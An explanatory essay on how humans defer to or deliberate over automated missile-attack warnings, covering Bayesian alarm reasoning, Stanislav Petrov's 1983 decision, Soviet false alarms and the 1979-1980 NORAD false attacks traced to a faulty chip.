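# When Minutes Are Short: Human Deference to Automated Attack Warnings, from Petrov, the Vincennes and Patriot to the Launch Decision

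## How an automated warning becomes a human decision

An attack warning system combines sensors, computers and people to report incoming missiles or aircraft early enough for somebody to act. The United States and the Soviet Union built the largest such systems during the Cold War, to detect a nuclear attack in the minutes between launch and impact. Warships and air defence batteries carry smaller versions linked to weapons. Because missiles move too fast for people to plot by hand, computers do the first sorting and produce a classification such as "missile launch" or "hostile aircraft". This classification, the warning verdict, goes to a person who has to decide whether to believe it.

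Automated warnings are sometimes wrong. In November 1979 American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to records published by the National Security Archive, and in June 1980 a faulty circuit produced more false attacks. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported American launches, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm that by some accounts reached President Boris Yeltsin. Nobody launched in any of these cases, but crews have fired in others. The US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew misread the ship's computer, which was right. American Patriot missile batteries destroyed friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, Iranian air defenders destroyed Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020, and a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18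 fighters in 2024.

### The steps of a warning

The fullest public descriptions concern American nuclear warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written by two US senators after the June 1980 alarms (Hart and Goldwater 1980), describes the warning chain. It starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so engineers have to make the satellites sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming operators with irrelevant detections. Nobody can object at this step, because the sensitivity was set long before.

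Software then compares the detection with stored signatures and produces the verdict. In a 2011 instruction, US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, split this work into detection (telling a launch from noise such as solar glare) and discrimination (telling a threatening launch from a harmless one). *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the instruction's acknowledgment that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". A verdict can also be wrong when the data are sound. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, tracked a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system registered it as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive.

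The first person who can object is the operator who releases the report. The 2011 rules for the regional systems that warn troops abroad required two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, so that nobody sent one by accident. A site commander could waive the second action in a crisis.

The warning centre's staff then compare the report with other sensors and form an attack assessment, judging whether the event is a real attack and how confident they are. In the timeline in Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), they must declare no, medium or high confidence. Most warnings end at this stage. From January 1979 through June 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's count, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences on detections and sensor changes, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian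 warning command, decided whether a threat was possible. The matter went to a second kind of conference, which brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only four times. The third kind, which includes the president, had never been held.

A national leader is the last person in the nuclear chain who can reject the warning. About a dozen senior advisers and commanders may join the call, but Blair reports that they listen passively unless the president asks for their views, and that some fail to join in time. The submarine, bomber and missile crews who receive a launch order check its codes to confirm that the order is genuine, but they cannot use the codes to check whether the attack is real.

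On a warship the same steps happen in one room, and the captain both judges the threat and decides whether to fire. Hart and Goldwater wanted those two jobs kept separate in nuclear warning, since both would have to be done under extreme pressure and involve different considerations. Blair describes them moving closer together, with Strategic Command, which would brief the president on strike options, also becoming more central in assessing the attack. He says its commander might simply call the president's mobile phone.

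### Deference, ratification and deliberation

A wrong warning verdict can pass all the way through a chain with a person at every step. Deference means acting on a warning verdict without weighing it against other available evidence. Ratification is formal approval that a person would have given regardless of the contrary evidence available at the time. Deliberation is a human decision that could have gone the other way on the evidence available at the time.

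So the test is whether the decision could have gone the other way on the evidence at hand. Nobody can rerun the event, so the answer has to come from traces of whether contrary evidence was within reach, whether anyone looked at it or spoke up, and whether the person who decided could have refused and had time to. Investigators may learn weeks later that a target was an airliner, but only what the crew could have known when they fired counts.

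The outcome of a decision does not show whether anyone deliberated. A captain who weighs all the evidence, fires and turns out to be wrong has still deliberated. A crew may approve a machine's correct verdicts for years without weighing them, and no one will notice, because approving and weighing look the same from outside as long as the machine is right. An officer who rejects every alarm out of habit has not deliberated either. Deliberation can also be quick. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* that people in a crisis rely on mental shortcuts and often decide by gut feeling. Such a decision still counts as deliberation if the evidence could have changed it.

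A human in the loop means a rule or design that requires a human to act before a weapon is used. Ratifying the automated warning fully satisfies that requirement, so having a human in the loop guarantees less than it seems to. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared cases from cars, airliners and missile defence and concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors.

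### Supervising a machine

Operators of modern warning and weapon systems seldom detect or track anything themselves. They exercise supervisory control, in which the machine does the task and a human monitors it and may intervene. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for space flight, where signals can take minutes or hours to arrive and a controller on the ground cannot steer a craft in real time. He let the on-board computer handle moment-to-moment control. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied the idea to US Army air defence in *The Human Side of Automation*. There, the problem is the target's speed rather than the craft's distance.

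Sheridan graded automation on a ten-level scale. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then acts. The difference matters for weapons because an operator who is distracted or still in doubt prevents the shot at level five but permits it at level six. Patriot crews can hand the engagement to the computer during a battle by switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode, and they can take it back.

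Taking back control from an automated system is hard. A supervisor has to know what correct behaviour looks like to spot a fault, but gets less practice at the task than the manual operators of earlier systems did. Hawley and colleagues add that even motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour.

They also describe operators who trust the system so completely that they skip checks they would otherwise make. Researchers use the term automation bias for the wider tendency to favour an automated system's output over contradictory information, or to stop looking for such information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong automated directive or warning without checking other sources, or despite what those sources show, as when a crew fires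 at an airliner because the software labelled it a missile. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a crew lets a real missile through because no alert sounded. No warning system is perfect, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that laboratory studies find both errors when the aid is imperfect.

Automation bias is a tendency, whereas deference is what a person did on a particular occasion. The damage deference does depends on how likely the warning was to be correct, which can be calculated.

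### What one alarm is worth

The belief that an alarm deserves depends on how often the sensor errs and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. Write A for "an attack is under way" and W for "the sensor gives a warning". Then

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

where P(A | W) means the probability of an attack given a warning. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real system.

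Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and that a sensor catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 peaceful days. A million days would include one attack on average, which the sensor would almost certainly catch, and about 1,000 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is therefore only about 1 in 1,000, even though the sensor stays quiet on 99.9% of peaceful days.

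We can add a second sensor that has the same error rates but works on a different physical principle, such as a radar to back up an infrared satellite. Agreement between two such sensors is called independent confirmation. About one of the first sensor's 1,000 false alarms will coincide by chance with a false alarm from the second. Over the million days, both sensors will report one real attack and one false one, so when both sound an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about one half.

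In a crisis, the chance of an attack before any warning is higher. If it is 1 in 1,000 on a given day, a thousand such days would include about one attack and one false alarm, so a warning from even one sensor would have about a 50% chance of being real.

The second result, from two sensors, holds only if their false alarms are independent. If whatever triggers a false alarm in the satellite always triggers one in the radar too, the second alarm adds nothing and the chance of attack stays at 1 in 1,000. If only 1 in 10 of the satellite's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radar, two alarms mean roughly a 1 in 100 chance of attack instead of 1 in 2.

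Separate warnings can share a cause. In June 1980 a single faulty circuit at NORAD put false missile counts on screens at both the bomber command's headquarters in Nebraska and the Pentagon. Sensors that work on different physics would have exposed that fault, but they help less when a real launch is not an attack. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. William Odom (1980), a White House military aide, reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the "fan" of one missile track, the area it might reach, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A satellite and a radar can both report such a launch correctly, but their agreement does not show that anyone intended an attack.

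The starting chance of 1 in 1,000 in the crisis example is a judgment, and a leader who has misread an opponent will carry that mistake into the reading of every later alarm. The error rate may also change, because site commanders may waive the second release action in the regional systems during a crisis. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, one alarm in the crisis example would mean about a 1 in 11 chance of attack.

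### What each error costs

Whether a given probability of attack justifies acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the harm from acting on a false warning, and M the harm from failing to act on a true one. Acting makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M).

A ship's captain who wrongly fires may kill an airliner full of people, and one who wrongly holds fire may lose the ship and much of the crew. These losses are similar in scale, and if the captain counts them as equal, the threshold for firing is a one-half probability that the attack is real. A single alarm in a crisis puts the probability almost exactly there. The threshold is lower for troops under missile attack, because a false alarm may mean only a needless dash to shelter. Hayes shows that American commanders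 built this trade-off into doctrine, which favours the fastest report for regional warning and accepts more false ones, but requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that real information ever meets that standard.

Some nuclear precautions similarly do little harm if the warning is false. In June 1980 the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent because an attack would still have required many further steps, all under senior control.

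A national leader who launches missiles on a false warning kills people on an enormous scale and invites a real nuclear attack in return, and nobody can call the missiles back. Suppose the leader judges this to be 99 times as bad as wrongly waiting. The threshold for launching then becomes a 99% probability that the attack is real, and two agreeing sensors that yield a probability of 50% fall far short of it.

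The danger of waiting is disputed. The defence commentator Peter Huessy argues that American forces can always wait, because the certainty of a response matters more than its speed. Blair's timeline gives this some support, because even when the president orders a launch on warning, meaning before any warhead has exploded, American submarines begin firing only after the first Russian warheads have landed. Hart and Goldwater were less comfortable with waiting, writing that missiles from enemy submarines close to the coast could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command network, so the few minutes before impact were precious. A leader who doubts that an order could still get out after impact, or whose weapons sit mostly in silos that the enemy can hit, will see more danger in waiting and accept weaker evidence for a launch.

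## Serpukhov-15, 1983: Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm

The Soviet Union kept many of its nuclear missiles in silos that an enemy could target, so its leaders had a reason to fire early if they saw an attack coming. In December 1982 the armed forces formally accepted a satellite system that could detect American launches within minutes. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system's computer reported American missiles in flight. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre south of Moscow, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

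Petrov was right, and he later became famous as the man who saved the world. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, praises the decision but doubts that it saved the world. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely that night because Soviet procedure did not rely on launching on a warning alone.

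### The alarm

The Soviets called their satellite warning system Oko ("eye"). Their ground radars could not detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon, which left leaders 15 minutes at most. The satellites watched for the launch itself, to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). They flew long elliptical orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields.

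It was hard for the satellites to pick out a launch from 35,000 to 40,000 km up. They had to spot a rocket two or three minutes after it left the ground, and every day they also saw thousands of aircraft take off on afterburner. These figures come from *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Поздеев, 2019), a memorial volume for General Yuri Votintsev, the first commander of the Soviet missile and space defence forces, which collects his writings and his colleagues' recollections.

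Computers analysed the satellite data automatically, though operators could also look at the picture from the sensors. On 26 September the computer first reported a single launch. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells the account in David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, the fullest of that night: a siren sounded, a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", and the system rated the report highly reliable. Within minutes the system reported more launches, five in most accounts, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's crew began to panic. He shouted over the intercom for them to sit down and work, and the Sun Journal quotes him as saying that his legs felt like cotton.

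According to Podvig's reconstruction, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They looked at the picture and saw no launch. Petrov then told the command post of the early-warning army, the next level up, that he judged the alarm false.

Accounts disagree about the visual check. A case study by the London institute Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented one and that readings from other satellites matched the first warning. Petrov had better grounds for doubt in Podvig's version, because a clear picture with no flame is evidence against a launch, while an obscured picture is not evidence either way. The agreement between satellites is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the alarm, which depends on one satellite's line of sight to the sun.

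Accounts also disagree about whether Petrov reported or waited. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that he "took no action" while the General Staff, the top of the military command, apparently called him for more information. Podvig, one of that paper's three authors, now writes that Petrov did make the report, drawing on sources that include Hoffman's 2006 interview with him. The later version fits Petrov's own account. If he had kept quiet, nobody would have contradicted the computer's alarm.

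### Why Petrov doubted the computer

Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for reporting the alarm as false, some based on the alarm itself and others on what he knew about the system and the Americans.

| Reason | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|
| The alarm showed about five missiles, and he had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds | The number came from the computer, the expectation from his training |
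| The computer gave its top reliability grade, which he thought impossible in those conditions | The computer's output, read with an engineer's knowledge of the system |
| The picture showed no launch, in Podvig's version | The same satellites' sensor data, before the software classified it |
| Ground radars had reported nothing | Separate sensors working on a different principle |
| The system was new and had raised false alarms before | Experience from before that night |
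| Relations were terrible, but an attack out of nowhere would have been "completely crazy" | Political judgment |

The number of missiles was probably the best of these. In the last section's crisis example, which used invented figures, a lone alarm had about a 50% chance of being real. If only one real attack in a hundred would open with a handful of missiles, that chance falls to about 1% for an alarm showing a handful. The software had counted the missiles correctly according to its rules, but it did not take into account whether anyone would start a war with five. Petrov's inference depended on his idea of American plans. If the Americans had found some reason to begin with five missiles, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

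The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it might seem. If satellites gave 30 minutes of warning and radars 15, radars would not have detected even real missiles for the first 15 minutes. Chatham House puts the time available for checks at 8 to 15 minutes, so radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack only at about the time that period ended.

Petrov knew the computer system unusually well for a duty officer. He had an engineering background and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. He was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. According to Chatham House, 12 Oko satellites had failed by then. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear specialist who met Petrov occasionally, thought it mattered that nobody had conditioned Petrov to tick boxes and accept the computer's assessment as final.

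But Petrov was not certain. He later put the odds at 50/50, yet he told his superiors in a firm voice that there was no attack. In the American system, the warning centre reports a level of confidence. If Petrov had reported his, his superiors would have had a much harder decision. Petrov did deliberate before deciding. He looked for contrary evidence, had a few minutes and the authority to reject the alarm, and by his own estimate could have gone the other way.

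### What the satellite probably saw

The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds. It comes from Forden and colleagues, who worked out the positions of the satellite and the sun and called the rest of the explanation a guess.

The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km above northern Europe, where it was night. Its view of the American missile fields was nearly edge-on, across the curve of the Earth. The designers had chosen this angle so that sunlight reflected from below would pass through enough air to be absorbed. But at the moment of the alarm, the sun was directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, as seen from the satellite.

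Any scattered high clouds over Malmstrom would have sat above most of the air that absorbs infrared light. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the angles allowed them to reflect it like mirrors into the satellite's infrared sensors. Different clouds would have lit up one after another, which would explain why the system reported one launch and then several. Forden and colleagues do not show that the clouds were there. They point out that in 1984 the Soviets apparently began using a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, so that two satellites would always see the missile fields from very different angles. One would expect this remedy if sunlight had caused the alarm.

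Later accounts tend to drop the caveat. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, says it was discovered that a satellite had mistaken the sun's reflection off clouds for a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such signals had failed.

The official Soviet finding was similar but not identical. A high-level commission reporting to the defence minister found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, according to Votintsev's 1993 memoir, which is Podvig's source. The memorial volume adds the recollections of an officer who sat on the commission. He gives no date and does not mention Petrov, but he describes Votintsev leading an inquiry near Serpukhov into a false satellite alarm of the highest danger level, which fits the 1983 case.

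The officer blamed the alarm on the satellite's field of view crossing the line between day and night. He argued that this briefly dazzled the detectors, as daylight dazzles a driver coming out of a dim tunnel. He wanted engineers to collect data on these crossings and adjust the software to allow for them. He does not mention clouds, but his explanation and the cloud explanation could both be true, since Forden and colleagues also place that line in the satellite's view, stretching across the North Pole.

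By the officer's account, the commission sat for three days and nights, almost without sleep and with very little recorded data from the satellite. Votintsev wanted to clear his crews and blamed the designers and the ministry department that had ordered the system. The designers' representatives blamed the crews. The officer came from the ordering department, so he had a side too, though he presents himself as the only one looking for the cause. Votintsev gave way with great difficulty, and they signed. The officer admits that a more skilful debater could have won with a different explanation.

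Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. The officer's account supports him about the designers, but says the commanding general argued that the crew was blameless. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. He said in 2004 that decorating him would have required somebody else to take the blame, above all the people who had built the system.

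### From the alarm to a launch order

Petrov worked several levels below anyone who could order a launch. Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the central command post of the General Staff. Each of these posts could assess the alarm for itself. The system sorted alarms by size, from a single target to a massive launch, and it appears to have sent some of them up the chain automatically. Podvig believes this happened on 26 September and that the first alarm reached the General Staff before Petrov had given his opinion.

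If the General Staff had accepted the alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call over a dedicated network. The participants almost certainly included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued the preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command connected its links so that an order could get through. It did not tell anyone to fire, so Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high.

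The General Staff would then have waited for proof of an attack, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could give the launch order only after that, and they could still choose not to. A Soviet designer told Podvig that the leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single explosion, go unanswered as a probable accident.

Soviet planners considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. The American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars close to American territory, so a decision based on warning alone would have been extremely rushed. Its planners relied instead on enough weapons surviving an attack to retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that about 15% of the mobile missile launchers would survive and could destroy 80 targets in the United States.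 In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still going on, but even then the order could come only after the first explosions.

### Whether Petrov averted a war

*The Man Who Saved the World*, a web page by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the popular version, in which Petrov called the alarm false despite protocol and pressure to act quickly, and may have saved the world from nuclear war. The point about protocol is doubtful, because Forden and colleagues describe Petrov's centre as responsible for validating satellite warnings, which would make rejecting a false one part of his job.

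Podvig objects that the popular version assumes a Soviet policy of launching on warning. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. In a 2022 post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he wrote that the higher command levels would certainly have recognised the alarm as false at some stage. If they had not, the most drastic step open to the leadership would have been the preliminary command. Podvig adds that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

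There are serious reasons to be more alarmed by the incident. Soviet leaders had worried about a surprise attack for years. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and led the country by September 1983, told his officers that their main objective was to avoid missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. On 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 269 people on board. They made that decision under time pressure and on poor identification, which is evidence against assuming Soviet caution that month.

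The evidence on Soviet launch policy is also less settled than Podvig's conclusion suggests. His own 2001 book on Russian strategic forces contains a chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, that lists launch on warning among the main Soviet options. It describes a procedure in which the supreme commander could order a launch once satellites had detected missiles and radars had confirmed them, without waiting for explosions. The chapter relies heavily on a 1995 book by Blair, which it calls the most complete public description of the system. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system made launch on warning technically possible, but he thinks the leaders would have found it far too risky.

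The preliminary command also carried risks. Podvig writes that it would have authorised a reserve command post to launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A false alarm would have met neither condition, but the command would have removed one barrier against a mistaken launch. Soviet forces might also have moved to higher alert at the same time. According to the 2001 chapter, the other side could interpret such a move as a willingness to strike. The United States might have responded with preparations of its own.

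Even so, the procedure in the 2001 chapter required radars to confirm the satellite warning. No missiles were in flight on 26 September, so under either version of Soviet policy the radars should have shown the alarm to be false within about 15 minutes. A launch would have required the radars to fail too, or the leaders to ignore their own rules. How frightened the leaders were therefore matters a great deal, and historians disagree about it. The National Security Archive's documents show that senior figures feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, challenges the common belief that the NATO exercise of November 1983 nearly provoked a Soviet attack.

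The better-supported view is that Petrov made a false alarm easier to dismiss and that others would probably have dismissed it without him. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if he had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and Petrov himself did not know. The Soviet designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the satellite data. It took courage for a lieutenant colonel to tell his superiors that the computers were wrong.

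### Soviet false alarms in the 1970s

Two earlier false alarms give some idea of how the higher command levels responded to them. On 13 January 1978, a senior party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. To show him how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his division or the army. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff, and the army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as a real one. Neither alarm started the launch procedure.

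These cases support Podvig, because in both the alarm reached the leadership, which did nothing rash. They are an imperfect test, though, since the 1978 alarm had a human cause that the army could discover by asking, and neither alarm came in a year as tense as 1983.

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles, an automatic order to go on combat alert. The order reached about thirty command centres. One division-level centre obeyed and put its unit on alert. Officers at the others concluded that the order was a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. They disbelieved an order, which a soldier has more reason to obey than a warning.

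Podvig attributes this scepticism partly to Soviet officers' expectation that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis, which made a sudden attack look wrong to them, and partly to their knowledge that their equipment was unreliable. In the memorial volume, General Vladimir Strelnikov, the early-warning army's first commander, recalled a control console four metres long with about a hundred hard-to-read indicators, which two people had to watch. The digit "1" had many meanings on the display, and four of them contradicted one another. A signal reading "Attention" meant a possible missile at the higher command posts but a full display at the radar sites. The designers later fixed these faults.

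Officers who distrust their equipment this much may also dismiss a real alarm. The surviving accounts do not explain how the other command centres knew that the alert order was a mistake, so it is impossible to tell how many officers checked and how many just assumed it was.

### A thin record

Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent. He works mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. The 2001 chapter acknowledges having "almost no information" about the command system it describes. The 1983 alarm became public only when Votintsev mentioned it in the 1990s. Most of what we know about events inside the control room comes from Petrov. Podvig sees no reason to doubt him, but there is little evidence to check his account against.

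Sources disagree even on basic facts. Podvig counts seven working satellites in September 1983, while Forden and colleagues write that the Soviets had placed nine in orbit, though the figures may count different things. More importantly, the officer on the commission insists that the false alarm stayed inside the warning system and never reached the country's main command posts, whereas Podvig believes that it went up automatically to the General Staff. If the officer is right, the leadership was further from a decision than Podvig thinks, but somebody in the lower ranks, perhaps Petrov, did more to keep the alarm from going further. One history of the Soviet warning forces dates the episode to July 1983. Podvig suspects an error, but N. G. Zavaliy, who wrote the history, had been chief of staff of the early-warning army, which received Petrov's report.

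## NORAD, 1979 and 1980: false attacks on American screens

American false alarms are better documented than Soviet ones. Two senators and the congressional auditors investigated them, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collects White House, Pentagon and NORAD papers the government has since released. The papers disagree about details, but for one night in June 1980 we can compare what the operators could see with what they did, almost minute by minute.

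### Four command posts and three kinds of conference

Four command posts watched for a missile attack on North America. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, had its post in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center was in the Pentagon, with a backup at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

Warning data reached these posts by two routes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which looked for submarine-launched missiles off the east and west coasts, sent their data straight to all four. The other sensors, including the BMEWS radars that would be the first to track intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union, reported only to NORAD. NORAD's computers analysed all the data and sent the results to the other posts. A duty officer in Nebraska or the Pentagon could therefore compare two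 displays for submarine-launched missiles, one with data from the sensors and one with NORAD's analysis.

When something ambiguous appeared, the duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. They held 1,622 in 1979 and 2,228 in the first half of 1980, when the rate was about twelve a day. The next step up, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior officers and set off protective measures such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. Only a missile attack conference would have included the president.

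Computers and communications equipment also produced false reports, separate from the detections that led to display conferences. Nobody kept records of these reports before June 1980, but NORAD's spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year.

Officers did not always follow the rules for these conferences. On 3 October 1979, the Mount Hebo radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile and reported with high confidence that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon centre put William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a threat assessment call. Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have started a further call to bring in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of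 the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered it but held off, which turned out to be right. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### The test attack of 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered NORAD's live warning display. Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

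By Brown's account, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began alerting others and checking. The Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced, and NORAD's staff were finding them too. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

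Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. NORAD did launch ten interceptors, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary on board.

The people in this case deliberated. They checked sensor data that contradicted the display, and it changed their minds. How quickly it did so is less certain. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset. But according to a headline on the National Security Archive's 2020 collection, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the missiles appeared. By Brown's account, the alarm was already over by then. Brown and the NORAD officers both had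 reason to present the system as reliable.

The cause of the false alarm is less clear than newspapers suggested when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of work. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the military spent $16 million on a separate test site.

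Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because human judgment had overridden a computer mistake. But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At about the same time, the display at Fort Ritchie briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

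Six days later the numbers stayed on the screens longer. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed the night from NORAD's chronology, Brown's memorandum, a Pentagon fact sheet and the senators' report. The times are in Eastern Daylight Time and are approximate because the documents differ by a minute or so.

| Time (a.m.) | On the screens | What people did |
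|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch (only Hart and Goldwater report this call) |
| 2:27 | | SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported all clear |
| 2:29 | SAC: missiles gone | SAC told crews to shut down engines but stay on board |
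| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, already landed | The Pentagon duty officer called a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
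| 2:54 | | NORAD gave a formal "no" |
| 2:57 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

Air Force personnel told the senators' investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's screen also showed 220 missiles as having already hit the country, which a telephone call could have disproved.

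It is unclear, then, why the duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had called the information false. Hart and Goldwater write that he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous". A threat assessment conference also automatically triggered protective measures, so a step meant to end the alarm sent another aircraft into the air. Pacific Command's plane stayed up for several hours.

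False missile counts reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June, after NORAD returned its computers to the 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error. SAC's display showed about 2,000 intercontinental missiles, Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed 6. Two minutes later SAC again sent crews to start their engines. A missile display conference opened and closed within about two minutes, after NORAD formally rejected the warning. SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, and the false numbers continued for ten of them.

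*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June 1980. This appears to be a mistake. Hart and Goldwater do not list one, and *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum from that day, puts the alarm below that level.

### The chip and the message full of zeros

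Investigators traced the June alarms to an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. It was part of a communications multiplexer, which put the results of NORAD's analysis into message form and sent them to the other command posts. The computers that analysed the sensor data were working properly.

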